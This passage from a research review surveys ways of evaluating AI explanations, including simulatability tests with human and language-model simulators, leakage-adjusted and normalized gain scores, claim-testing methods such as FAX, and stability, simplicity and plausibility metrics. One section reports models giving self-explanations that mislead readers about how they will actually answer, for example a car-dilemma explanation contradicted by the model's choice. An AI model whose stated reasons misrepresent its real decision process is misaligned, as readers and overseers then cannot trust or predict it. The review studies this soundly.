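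The gains also depended on how well a judge could predict without explanations. The stronger judge was already right on 82% of the questions with added facts, and explanations raised this by only one point. The weaker judge started at 60% and gained 21.5 points. People gained most on these questions, so the judges are a poor guide to which changes make explanations useful to people. On questions that both people and the weaker judge answered, their predictions matched about 60% of the time. Small differences between the judges' results deserve little weight, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. In a few rows, overall accuracy is higher than the share of questions the judge answered, which is impossible if declining to answer counts as wrong.

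Explanations made the judges less likely to repeat the model's original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. On follow-up questions, GPT-4's post-hoc explanations led the weaker judge to repeat wrong answers 30 percentage points less often. But with changed premises, explanations had almost no such effect on wrong answers.

### Why a null result is hard to interpret

If explanations do not improve people's predictions, they may be unfaithful to the model, too hard to understand or unnecessary. The study may also be too small to detect an improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65%, a study that compares two groups needs roughly 1,500 independent predictions from each. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 responses for each method and kind of data. Their before-and-after design is more efficient than comparing two separate groups, but answers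 from the same person are not independent.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial task with a known correct explanation to isolate the effect of faithfulness. A simulated AI sorted graphs of values over time into two classes, and highlighting was meant to show the part of each graph that determined its class. The highlighting overlapped with the correct region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. The 200 participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more. They could see the highlighting during the test, but it did not show which class the AI had chosen.

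People predicted less accurately with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%, so poor explanations can account for some null results. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. But even with perfectly correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. People may therefore fail for reasons other than an unfaithful explainer, and a better faithfulness score does not guarantee better predictions.

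People can struggle to predict a model's output even when they have the complete model in front of them. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through the calculations of small models by hand and analysed the answers of 930. Participants then predicted the output after one input value changed, using their earlier calculations but without repeating them on the form. They were right 77% of the time for decision trees, 62% for logistic regression and 54% for tiny neural networks, where guessing would give 50%. Since the information they saw was complete and faithful, the result for neural networks must come from the difficulty of using it, as was probably true of Arora and colleagues' linear model.

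Changing how an explanation is presented may help where another presentation has failed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations of a model that estimates house prices. Only explanations that gave intervals instead of single values significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. Participants estimated both the true price and the AI's estimate, so the test could distinguish knowledge of houses from knowledge of the model.

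Explanations can also be unnecessary, as when Hong and Roth's participants already expected the right answer to a question that had barely changed. Researchers can check for this by measuring accuracy without explanations and including inputs for which people find the model's output hard to predict. Giving another group explanations known to be correct would help separate the other two causes. If that group improves and the group with the usual explanations does not, the problem is probably the explainer. If neither improves, the explanations may be too hard to use, or the task may require information they do not contain.

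Gains in prediction accuracy can be ambiguous too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a follow-up that used a language model as the judge, found that Llama 3's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 percentage points when predicting Llama 3, but also by an average of 18.2 points when predicting two other models. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the questions, not about Llama 3 in particular. In Baer and colleagues' study, some people predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked which one it had used.

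## Simulatability tested with language models in place of people

Detecting a modest gain in accuracy can take thousands of predictions, and few studies with human participants have collected that many. Language models make such numbers affordable. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator in 24,560 experimental settings at a total cost of about $7. They regard the results as an approximation that can justify investing in human studies but not replace them.

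A language model in such a test can stand in for a person, in which case its gains from explanations should match people's. It can also be used to measure whether an explanation contains information that predicts the explained model's behaviour, even if people couldn't use that information. These purposes can conflict. In Hong and Roth's study, the language-model judges gained far more from explanations than the human participants did, and the weaker judge gained most.

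### Explanations that give the answer away

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed an early test of this kind for explanations in ordinary language. They trained T5, a language model, to predict another model's answers from the question and the explanation. High accuracy can mean very little, because many explanations give away the answer. For a question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, the answer was "exhaustion" and the explanation was that they are likely to be exhausted. T5 could work out the answer from the explanation alone for about 85% of human-written explanations in a collection of common-sense questions, and for about 97% in a collection about how two sentences relate to each other.

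Hase and colleagues therefore had the simulator predict each answer three times: from the question, from the explanation, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if it is enough for a correct prediction on its own. The gain of a group of explanations is the simulator's accuracy with both question and explanation, minus its accuracy with the question alone. The leakage-adjusted score gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight:

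LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 70% to 95% for those 80 and falls from 60% to 55% for the other 20. The overall gain is 19 percentage points, but the adjusted score is (25 − 5)/2 = 10.

On the task about pairs of sentences, one method's explanations let the simulator predict 99.97% of the answers, but their score after adjusting for leakage was only 4.3 points, about the same as for human-written explanations. However, explanations that give the answer away still determine half of the adjusted score. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks the answer, and that it can be high even if all but one do.

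Three of the researchers acted as the simulator in 600 cases to check whether T5 was a good substitute for a person. They agreed with T5 78% of the time about whether an explanation leaked, but much less often about whether it helped. Of the 159 explanations that turned a wrong prediction by T5 into a right one, only 50 did the same for the human simulator, and 104 made no difference. A score from T5 is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular explanation would help a person.

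### Students that see explanations only in training

Pruthi and colleagues avoided leaks by never showing explanations of the test inputs. In their test, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, the model under study, from examples of its outputs. A second copy of the student also receives explanations of those examples. Both copies then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without any explanations:

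value of the explanations = A(student trained with them) − A(student trained without them)

Here A is the share of test inputs on which the student and the teacher give the same output.

Each explanation highlighted the 10% of words that an attribution method ranked highest. Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of teaching with these explanations. One trained the student to concentrate its attention (the weights that control how strongly each word influences the result) on the highlighted words. The other also trained the student to predict which words were highlighted. The table shows results for the first way, with a BERT student that learned from 1,000 film reviews.

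| Words highlighted during training | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Random words | 90.6% |
| Code for the teacher's verdict | 82.8% |
| LIME | 91.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% |
| Words with most of the teacher's attention | 93.9% |

The "code" highlighted the first tenth of the review if the verdict was favourable and the next tenth if it was not. A simulator that saw this highlighting at test time could predict every verdict, but a student that saw it only in training did worse than one given no explanations.

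The measured value of an explanation depends on how much the student still has to learn. In a question-answering experiment, explanations raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and by 2.9 points with 4,000, but the benefit disappeared with 16,000. The student's design also matters, since rankings of the attribution methods agreed only moderately across different students and ways of teaching, with an average rank correlation of 0.52.

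Pruthi and colleagues also tested 30 people, who studied 40 reviews with highlighted words and then predicted the model's outputs on 20 others. Accuracy was 75% after random highlighting, 69% after highlighting based on attention and 68% after LIME. With ten people per group, none of the differences was significant, so the study doesn't confirm or refute the ranking from the student models. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) cites the mismatch as a reason to give simulators the same information that participants in a human study would see.

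*Learning to Scaffold* (2022) later used the student test to optimize explanations so that students learn more from them. Hong and Roth compared the gains of student models with those of a language model judge. For attributions turned into sentences with a template, the two gains were weakly or even negatively correlated, so explanations that help a judge that reads them are not always good for training a student.

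### Precision and generality

A self-explanation often implies something about other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, readers will expect it to give the same answer about penguins. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested such implications in three steps:

1. A language model writes follow-up questions that the explanation seems to bear on, such as the one about penguins.
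2. A simulator decides what answer the explanation implies for each question. Questions for which it implies no answer are dropped.
3. The original model answers the remaining questions.

The results give two scores:

precision = the share of remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two remaining questions

Precision resembles the validity of an ExSum rule because both are measured only on the cases to which a claim applies. Generality serves a similar purpose to coverage, but measures how varied those cases are rather than how many there are.

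On yes-or-no questions, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, which Chen and colleagues consider low. But their framework has no equivalent of sharpness, which would show how often the predictions would be right by chance, and they did not measure how well the simulator could predict without the explanation. Explanations with 80% precision could therefore improve the simulator's predictions a lot or not at all. Precision does detect very bad explanations, since it fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected.

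GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for people in the second step. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with human annotators was 0.49, and the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.50. GPT-3's agreement with the annotators was 0.34. An agreement of 0.50 means that even people often disagreed about what an explanation implied.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the precision measure to longer texts. Because the model could write almost anything, the simulator predicts a set of outputs, such as all that mention certain facts. The explanation is precise if the model's actual output is in this set.

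### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues added the missing baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A language model answers a question and explains its answer. The simulator sees the question, the answer and a similar second question, and predicts how the model will answer the second one. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the simulator's accuracy over many pairs of questions, the normalized simulatability gain is

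NSG = (A with explanations − A without explanations) / (1 − A without explanations)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. Out of 100 predictions, the simulator made 30 errors without explanations and 21 with them. The explanations may have corrected nine errors and caused none, or corrected 15 and caused six. A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means that they caused more errors than they corrected.

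Dividing by the remaining errors makes results with different baselines easier to compare, but it also magnifies chance differences when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 0.95, one more correct prediction in 100 raises the score by 0.20.

The result depends heavily on the second question. Mayne and colleagues criticize several earlier ways of choosing it. Inserting random words often changes nothing relevant. Changing one fact at a time can describe impossible people, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after the age of 40. Questions written by a language model may require knowledge that the explanation does not contain. For example, a model might explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict its answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the simulator would also need the model's estimate of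 a dollar bill's weight.

They therefore paired existing cases from public datasets. They turned each row, such as the data on one patient or employee, into a short description and paired it with another row that differed in at most two features. Five of the datasets contain records of real people and cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income and bank marketing. A sixth, on employees who leave their jobs, is synthetic. For the seventh, the researchers generated dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. They drew 7,000 pairs, 1,000 from each dataset.

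They tested 18 language models and used five simulators, four of which were among the 18. The table shows average results for six of the 18. The number after some names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model that explains its answers | Simulator accuracy without explanations | Simulator accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
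| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It grew steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones, and a small open model scored highest. Developers have released more capable models since the experiments were run in January 2026, and the lack of a consistent trend makes these results a poor basis for guessing how the newer models would score.

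The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. The researchers also tried questions about social stereotypes, for which a language model wrote the second question in each pair. Here the gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. Explanations may be unusually helpful when the questions are short lists of facts about a patient or employee.

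Even a perfect explanation could not raise the score to 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. A simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of the shortfall.

### How much of the gain is specific to the model

Any sensible explanation of why a patient might have heart disease could help a simulator, even if it doesn't describe the model that gave the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain for the top three models in each family.

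| Family | Own explanations | Explanations by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were significantly better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. But in the same results, explanations by other models provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of it came from information that a different model could supply.

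The remaining advantage may not come from a model observing its own computation. If a model has learned that age is the main risk for heart disease, it will probably rely on that both when it answers and when it explains its answers. If another model stressed cholesterol instead, the first model's explanation would be the better guide to its own answers, even if it had no access to the process that produced them. The source of the advantage doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the model.

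Explanations also reduced simulators' bias toward expecting the answer to change. When the explained model gave the same answer to both questions, simulators wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues see this as a genuine benefit, but an explanation might reduce the bias only by making the original answer sound well founded.

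Hase and Bansal guarded against this by making the output change in half of their test cases. Mayne and colleagues balanced the true labels of the cases but not the models' answers, so predicting "no change" may have been a good strategy. If, for example, the models gave the same answer to both questions in 70% of pairs, then for three of the five simulators the whole gain would come from those pairs, and explanations would have made predictions slightly worse where the answer changed. Comparing the simulators with a rule that always repeats the original answer would show how much this matters. However, this strategy cannot easily explain the advantage of self-explanations, since explanations by other models supported the same answers.

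### Explanations that leave every simulator wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. Among the ten models for which they report the share of highly misleading explanations, it ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, hitting the men again. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue. In the income data, by contrast, failures were no more common than usual when the two people differed in race or sex, but more common when they differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues infer that most failures occur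 because complicated reasons are hard to put into words rather than because of an attempt to hide bias.

The percentages are upper limits on how often explanations misled every simulator. The definition does not require any simulator to have been right before reading the explanation, so the count includes cases that all five would have got wrong anyway.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

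ConSim evaluates concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal computations in terms of concepts such as "dentistry". The simulator reads a description of the task and, in most versions, 20 examples with the model's outputs and explanations. It then predicts the model's outputs for 20 new inputs without seeing explanations of them. ConSim ranks the explanation methods by comparing each pair under identical conditions and counting how often each method wins.

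Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment with different models and more datasets, and found roughly the same ranking of the methods. They also tested LIME and justifications written by a language model, using four simulators with up to 15 billion parameters. Explanations brought small improvements with three simulators, while the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the opposite pattern.

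The small gains led them to ask how the simulators were making their predictions. The classifier under study was wrong on half of the test inputs by design, so a simulator that always chose the correct class would score 0.5. But simulators given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about it. Presumably the same texts were hard for both models, and both made the same mistakes.

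Poché and colleagues propose that simulators mainly classify the texts themselves and pay little attention to explanations. Several other results fit this hypothesis:

- For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons by their biographies, one method described "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "D.D.S.". Another listed words like "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712.
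- Telling simulators explicitly to reproduce the classifier's output, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.
- Explanations helped most on texts with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators could rely less on their own judgement.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that simulators do not use explanations. The explanations may have contained little information that the simulators lacked.

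### Hidden class names and a baseline that wins by leaking them

ConSim includes a version meant to prevent simulators from solving the task directly. It replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so a simulator has to infer each label's meaning from the examples and explanations. This rewards explanations that reveal the class names, because a simulator that has matched "Class_0" to "surgeon" can classify the biographies itself again.

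To show how serious this is, Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose only concept for each class is the class name. It explains "Class_0" with the word "surgeon" and contains nothing about how the classifier recognizes surgeons. This baseline beat every genuine concept method. Removing the class names would not solve the problem, because synonyms and closely related words also reveal them.

They recommend five changes to such tests:

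- Include many inputs on which the model is wrong.
- Add a baseline that only leaks the class names.
- Use several simulators, report the results for each, and prefer more capable ones.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable results, and report the size and statistical significance of each effect.
- Choose tasks that are new or difficult enough that simulators cannot solve them from prior knowledge.

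Their own simulators were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so more capable ones might make better use of explanations.

### Which of these faults affect the normalized gain

A leak like the one in ConSim cannot raise the normalized gain, because the simulator already knows the model's answer to the first question, with or without the explanation. A simulator also cannot score well just by solving the task, since the formula subtracts what it achieves without the explanation. Correct answers would often differ from the explained models' answers anyway, because those models' average accuracy ranged from 39% to about 68% on the six datasets with known answers. Mayne and colleagues also report separate results for five simulators, with confidence intervals.

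Even with the subtraction, a perfectly faithful explanation can score poorly, because a simulator that relies on its own opinion of each patient would gain nothing from it. The results depend on the simulator. The two strongest had an accuracy of 78% to 79% without explanations and gained about 5 percentage points, while the other three started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 to 12. Dividing each gain by the simulator's error rate without explanations narrows this difference but does not remove it. The normalized gains are about 23% to 24% for the two strongest simulators and 33% to 36% for the others. Scores from different sets of simulators are therefore not comparable.

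Familiar data may be another shared weakness. The seven datasets are well known, and Gemini 3 Pro recognized the source of the diabetes questions in four explanations. If the simulator and the explained model have learned the same facts about a dataset, the simulator can predict many answers without any explanation, so explanations have less room to improve its predictions.

The ranking of models also depends on the baseline. A further experiment with the Qwen models measured gain relative to the simulator's accuracy without the original question and answer. Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the lowest score in the main experiment, had the highest gain in its family. This model chose the same class for almost every case, so the simulator could predict most of its behaviour from a single answer.

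Neither of these tests shows that people would benefit. Hong and Roth's participants barely improved with self-explanations, though on different questions and with an older model. A normalized gain of 30% is evidence that an explanation contains usable information, but a human study is needed to establish whether readers can use it.

### Checking whether the implied behaviour occurs

The tests so far score an explanation after a model has produced it. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, use a similar test to correct it before anyone reads it. They study systems in which a language model explains a different model with the help of tools such as SHAP. These systems can turn unreliable attributions into fluent and convincing prose. Their method, FAX, adds four steps:

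1. It splits the draft explanation into separate claims, for example that an agent in a game crafted a stone pickaxe because it wanted to collect iron.
2. It checks what evidence supports each claim and marks those that rest only on unreliable tools or on the language model's general knowledge.
3. It tests the marked claims by changing the input and running the model again. If removing everything related to iron does not change the action, the claim fails.
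4. It rewrites the explanation, keeping claims that passed, correcting or removing those that failed, and leaving out the undecided ones or expressing them with caution.

Kim and colleagues evaluated FAX in Crafter, an open-world game, with three agents they had trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters. For each explanation, a language model derived five predictions about what the agent would do in altered situations. The researchers then ran the agent in those situations and counted how many predictions came true. This score is similar to Chen and colleagues' precision, but here the language model only makes the predictions, and the agent's actions determine whether they are right.

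| Method | Share of predictions that came true |
|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 |
| Output of several tools, without a language model | 0.20 |
| Tools and language model, claims not tested | 0.17 |
| The same, with the draft reconsidered but not tested | 0.18 |
| FAX | 0.46 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft had almost no effect, so the improvement came from testing the claims against the agent. All versions that used a language model scored at least 0.96 for fluency, so fluency was a poor indicator of accuracy.

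Some of the advantage may arise because FAX checks its claims by editing the game state, and the evaluation scores them the same way. Each explanation is also tested on different predictions, so one that makes a few simple claims may have an easier test. Even after the checks, more than half of the implied predictions were wrong. Kim and colleagues used the same language model to write and evaluate the explanations, and did not test whether the explanations helped people predict the agents better.

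They also tested FAX on three familiar datasets, about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where a random explanation would score 0.5. A language model that used no explanation tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX at 0.70. It could apparently use general knowledge to predict how a classifier would respond to, say, a higher glucose level. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers, which made general knowledge less useful. The language model's score without tools fell to 0.60 or 0.68 (the paper gives both figures), while FAX scored 0.71. On the original datasets, an explanation could thus score well by describing the subject correctly, even if it was written without any information about the particular classifier.

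## Stability, simplicity and plausibility, and how far the scores agree

Tests of faithfulness and simulatability compare an explanation with what the model does. Researchers also score three qualities that don't require this comparison. An explainer is stable if similar inputs get similar explanations. An explanation is simple if it concentrates on a few features, and plausible if it matches what people would have pointed to.

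Dembinsky and colleagues include these qualities in a wider scheme that sorts their 41 groups of measures by seven properties. The first two properties concern how easily people can take in an explanation, and the other five are technical.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is short |
| Plausibility | The explanation matches human expectations |
| Coverage | Every input or output has an explanation |
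| Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Consistency | Repeating the method gives the same explanation |
| Efficiency | The method is fast and works with many models |

In this scheme, "fidelity" corresponds to faithfulness, "continuity" to stability and "parsimony" to simplicity. Eighteen of the 41 groups measure fidelity directly and 12 relate to plausibility, while coverage, consistency and efficiency have only one or two each. The scheme includes only scores that need no human participants. ExSum's scores measure whether a general rule drawn from the explanations holds, which none of the seven properties covers.

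Dembinsky and colleagues put fidelity first, because an explanation that doesn't have to be correct can be arbitrary. Their example is an explainer that names the same concept for every input. This explainer is as consistent, continuous and parsimonious as possible, but is unlikely to describe the model correctly.

### Stability

Bhatt and colleagues measure instability by comparing the explanation φ(x) of an input with the explanations of its neighbours:

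max sensitivity = the largest distance between φ(x) and φ(z), over all inputs z that lie within a radius r of x and get the same output

Average sensitivity uses the mean distance instead of the largest. Low values mean stable explanations. A variant that Akhavan Rahnama describes divides each distance between explanations by the distance between their inputs, so a given change in the explanation counts for more if the inputs are almost identical. Researchers often make small random changes to the input and record the largest effect on the explanation, but this can miss the worst case.

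Very unstable explanations are hard to trust, and someone could exploit the instability to manipulate them. But where a model's behavior changes abruptly between similar inputs, a correct explanation should change too. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants under 25 on their savings and everyone else on their income. It rejects two applicants who are identical except that one is 24 and the other 25. A correct explanation attributes the first rejection to low savings and the second to low income. An explainer that always gave savings and income equal weight would be perfectly stable but wrong about both applicants.

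Comparing only inputs with the same output avoids some of these cases. It rules out comparing "good" with "not good", for example, because the sentiment scorer gives them different scores. It doesn't help with the lender, whose model rejects both applicants. Akhavan Rahnama's blame problem therefore applies to stability too. If a little noise changes an explanation, the reason may be that the model itself is sensitive to the noise.

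Some researchers also want explanations to stay the same when developers retrain the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features carry the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across models and free of ties. Suppose a dataset lists height in both centimetres and inches, and each retrained model is equally likely to rely more on either column. A fixed ranking of the two columns is then wrong for half the models. Averaging the attributions over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves the columns tied. Dembinsky and colleagues don't require different models to have similar explanations, since models can reach the same output by different reasoning.

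### Simplicity

Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity by the entropy of the attributions. They first turn the attributions into shares, ignoring their signs:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The complexity is 0 if one feature has the whole attribution, ln 2 (about 0.69) if two features have equal shares, and ln d if d features do. For explanations in other forms, researchers count the rules in a rule set, the levels of a decision tree or the words in a paragraph.

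A low complexity can hide large effects that cancel each other. For "not good", occlusion gives "good" −0.30 and "not" −0.80, so the shares are 27% and 73% and the complexity is 0.59. The Shapley values are +0.05 and −0.45, so the shares are 10% and 90% and the complexity is 0.33. Both methods explain the same sentiment scorer, but the Shapley explanation is simpler because the two effects of "good", +0.40 and −0.30, almost cancel in the average.

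An explainer that gave all the attribution to one random word in each text would get a perfect score of 0 every time. No short rule could predict which word it would pick, so a reader would learn nothing general from its explanations.

### Plausibility

The usual test of plausibility compares an explanation with human annotations. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, use average precision for this. Going down the explainer's ranking, they measure what share of the words so far the annotators also marked:

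average precision = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the share of the top i words that the annotators marked, and Rᵢ is the share of all marked words that are among the top i. Suppose annotators marked two of the four words in a text, and the explainer ranks these first and third. The precision is 1 at the first marked word and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking of the four words would score 0.68 on average, so plausibility scores mean little without a random baseline.

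A correct explanation of a flawed model is likely to get a low plausibility score. For the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow, annotators would mark the animal, while a correct explanation would highlight the background. An explainer that wrongly highlighted the wolf would score better and hide the flaw. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people who see a plausible heatmap can't tell whether the model and the explainer are both right or both wrong. They also warn that highlighting the centre of every picture can score well.

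Even so, comparing explanations with a known or annotated answer is the most common approach in their review, used in 119 publications. The comparison can test faithfulness if researchers built the data so that they know which features the model must use, but it mainly tests plausibility if the answer comes from annotators.

### Do faithfulness scores agree with each other?

Shanklin and colleagues proved that measures of faithfulness can conflict, but didn't show how often they do for real models. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to find out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using methods that psychologists developed to check the reliability of tests. They explained the predictions of one image classifier, which was 86% accurate, on 10,000 small photographs. They compared four explainers and an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier.

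The first check was whether a score ranks the explainers in the same order for every image. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it is random, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any score was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank varied less than those of the other explainers. The average scores over all 10,000 images were precise but a poor guide to which explainer was best for a particular image.

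The scores also ranked the explainers differently on average. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour, starting with the most relevant, an explainer that multiplies each pixel by its gradient ranked best. When they started with the least relevant, it ranked worst, and the edge detector was among the best. The edge detector did well partly because it gives uniform areas low relevance, and painting over them removes little information.

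Another score changes one pixel at a time and correlates the effects with the attributions. Across images, its correlation with the test that removes the most relevant pixels first was between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the explainer. Even two versions of that removal test, one replacing pixels with the average colour and the other with random colours, had a correlation of only 0.57 to 0.77.

Tomsett and colleagues present these results as proof that scores can be unreliable, but do not claim that they always are. Faults in the tests caused some of the disagreement, and ROAD later reduced those faults.

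More recent work has found closer agreement. *DocXEval* (2026) compares explainers for models that process documents using more than text. Five faithfulness scores, including AOPC, faithfulness correlation and a sufficiency score, ranked the explainers in similar orders. Sufficiency scores can therefore conflict with scores based on deletion, but do not always. A sixth faithfulness score correlated moderately with other scores (about 0.5 to 0.65), and two others did not correlate with the rest at all. Three measures of complexity agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.66.

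These correlations combine results from many datasets and models, which can be misleading. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a new score and compares it with established ones. The new score's correlation with infidelity was 0.12 over all the results, but 0.43 within a single combination of dataset, model and data split. Its correlation with the faithfulness correlation score fell from 0.63 to 0.45. The figures for a single combination matter more to someone choosing an explainer for a particular model, and at these levels two scores will often favour different explainers.

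### Four qualities compared in one study

Sun and colleagues scored the same explanations on faithfulness, plausibility, simulatability and complexity. They used BERT and a similar model, BART, to decide whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and to check a claim against evidence (FEVER). The explanations highlighted single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases, with one member of each pair from each part of the input. The researchers computed each kind using Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, which gave 12 comparisons across the two models and two tasks. Since phrases contain more words, they adjusted the number of explanations so that each kind covered the same number of words.

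No kind of explanation was best on every measure. Single words had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 comparisons and word pairs in the other five, while phrase pairs had the best sufficiency in seven. Different explanations of real models therefore scored best on the two measures of faithfulness, as they did in the worked example with features a, b and c. Phrase pairs also had the best simulatability in nine comparisons, and they raised a simulator's F1 score by up to 7.9 points.

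Sun and colleagues conclude that phrase pairs are more plausible than single words and that plausibility trades off against comprehensiveness. The random baselines weaken the first conclusion. The table compares the average precision, in percent, of the best of the three methods with that of a random selection.

| Model and task | Single words: best method | Random words | Phrase pairs: best method | Random phrase pairs |
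|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 77.6 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 77.0 |
| BERT, FEVER | 61.1 | 63.1 | 72.2 | 67.5 |
| BART, SNLI | 73.7 | 73.3 | 82.8 | 70.0 |
| BART, FEVER | 59.4 | 60.9 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

On FEVER, even random phrase pairs agreed with the annotators better than any single-word method did. Much of the advantage therefore comes from showing phrases, regardless of which ones. Across all three methods, phrase pairs beat their random baseline in seven of 12 cases, and single words did so in two. Phrase pairs did better on a stricter test that requires both members of a pair to match the annotators' pair, beating random selection in 11 of 12 cases.

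The simulatability result also has a weakness, because the simulator saw highlighting on the test inputs as well as during training. Pruthi and colleagues used a code to show that the position of highlighted words can reveal the answer, contrary to Sun and colleagues' argument that highlighting adds no information to the input.

Sun (2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, and argues that no single measure is enough for all purposes. The results are consistent with that view, although three kinds of explanation are too few to establish a general trade-off between any two qualities.

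### Two faithfulness scores for written explanations

Scores for self-explanations may agree even less. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two published scores to explanations written by four language models.

The first score is the average of three tests:

- Whether the explanation can answer questions that the model derived from it.
- Whether the model changes its answer when given a version of the explanation rewritten to support another answer.
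- Whether the model recognizes that it lacks information once the words it called important are gone.

The second score uses only a rewriting test. The model makes the smallest edits to its explanation that would support a different answer, then answers the question again given the edited explanation. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. To compare the scores, Dhaini and colleagues also converted the first into a label of faithful or unfaithful, using the 75th percentile for each model and dataset as the cut-off.

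On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, the two verdicts conflicted for 48.3% of explanations. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral 7B to 54.2% for Llama 70B. Over all six datasets it was 50.4%, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. This is more surprising because the tests are similar, since the first score also includes a rewriting test.

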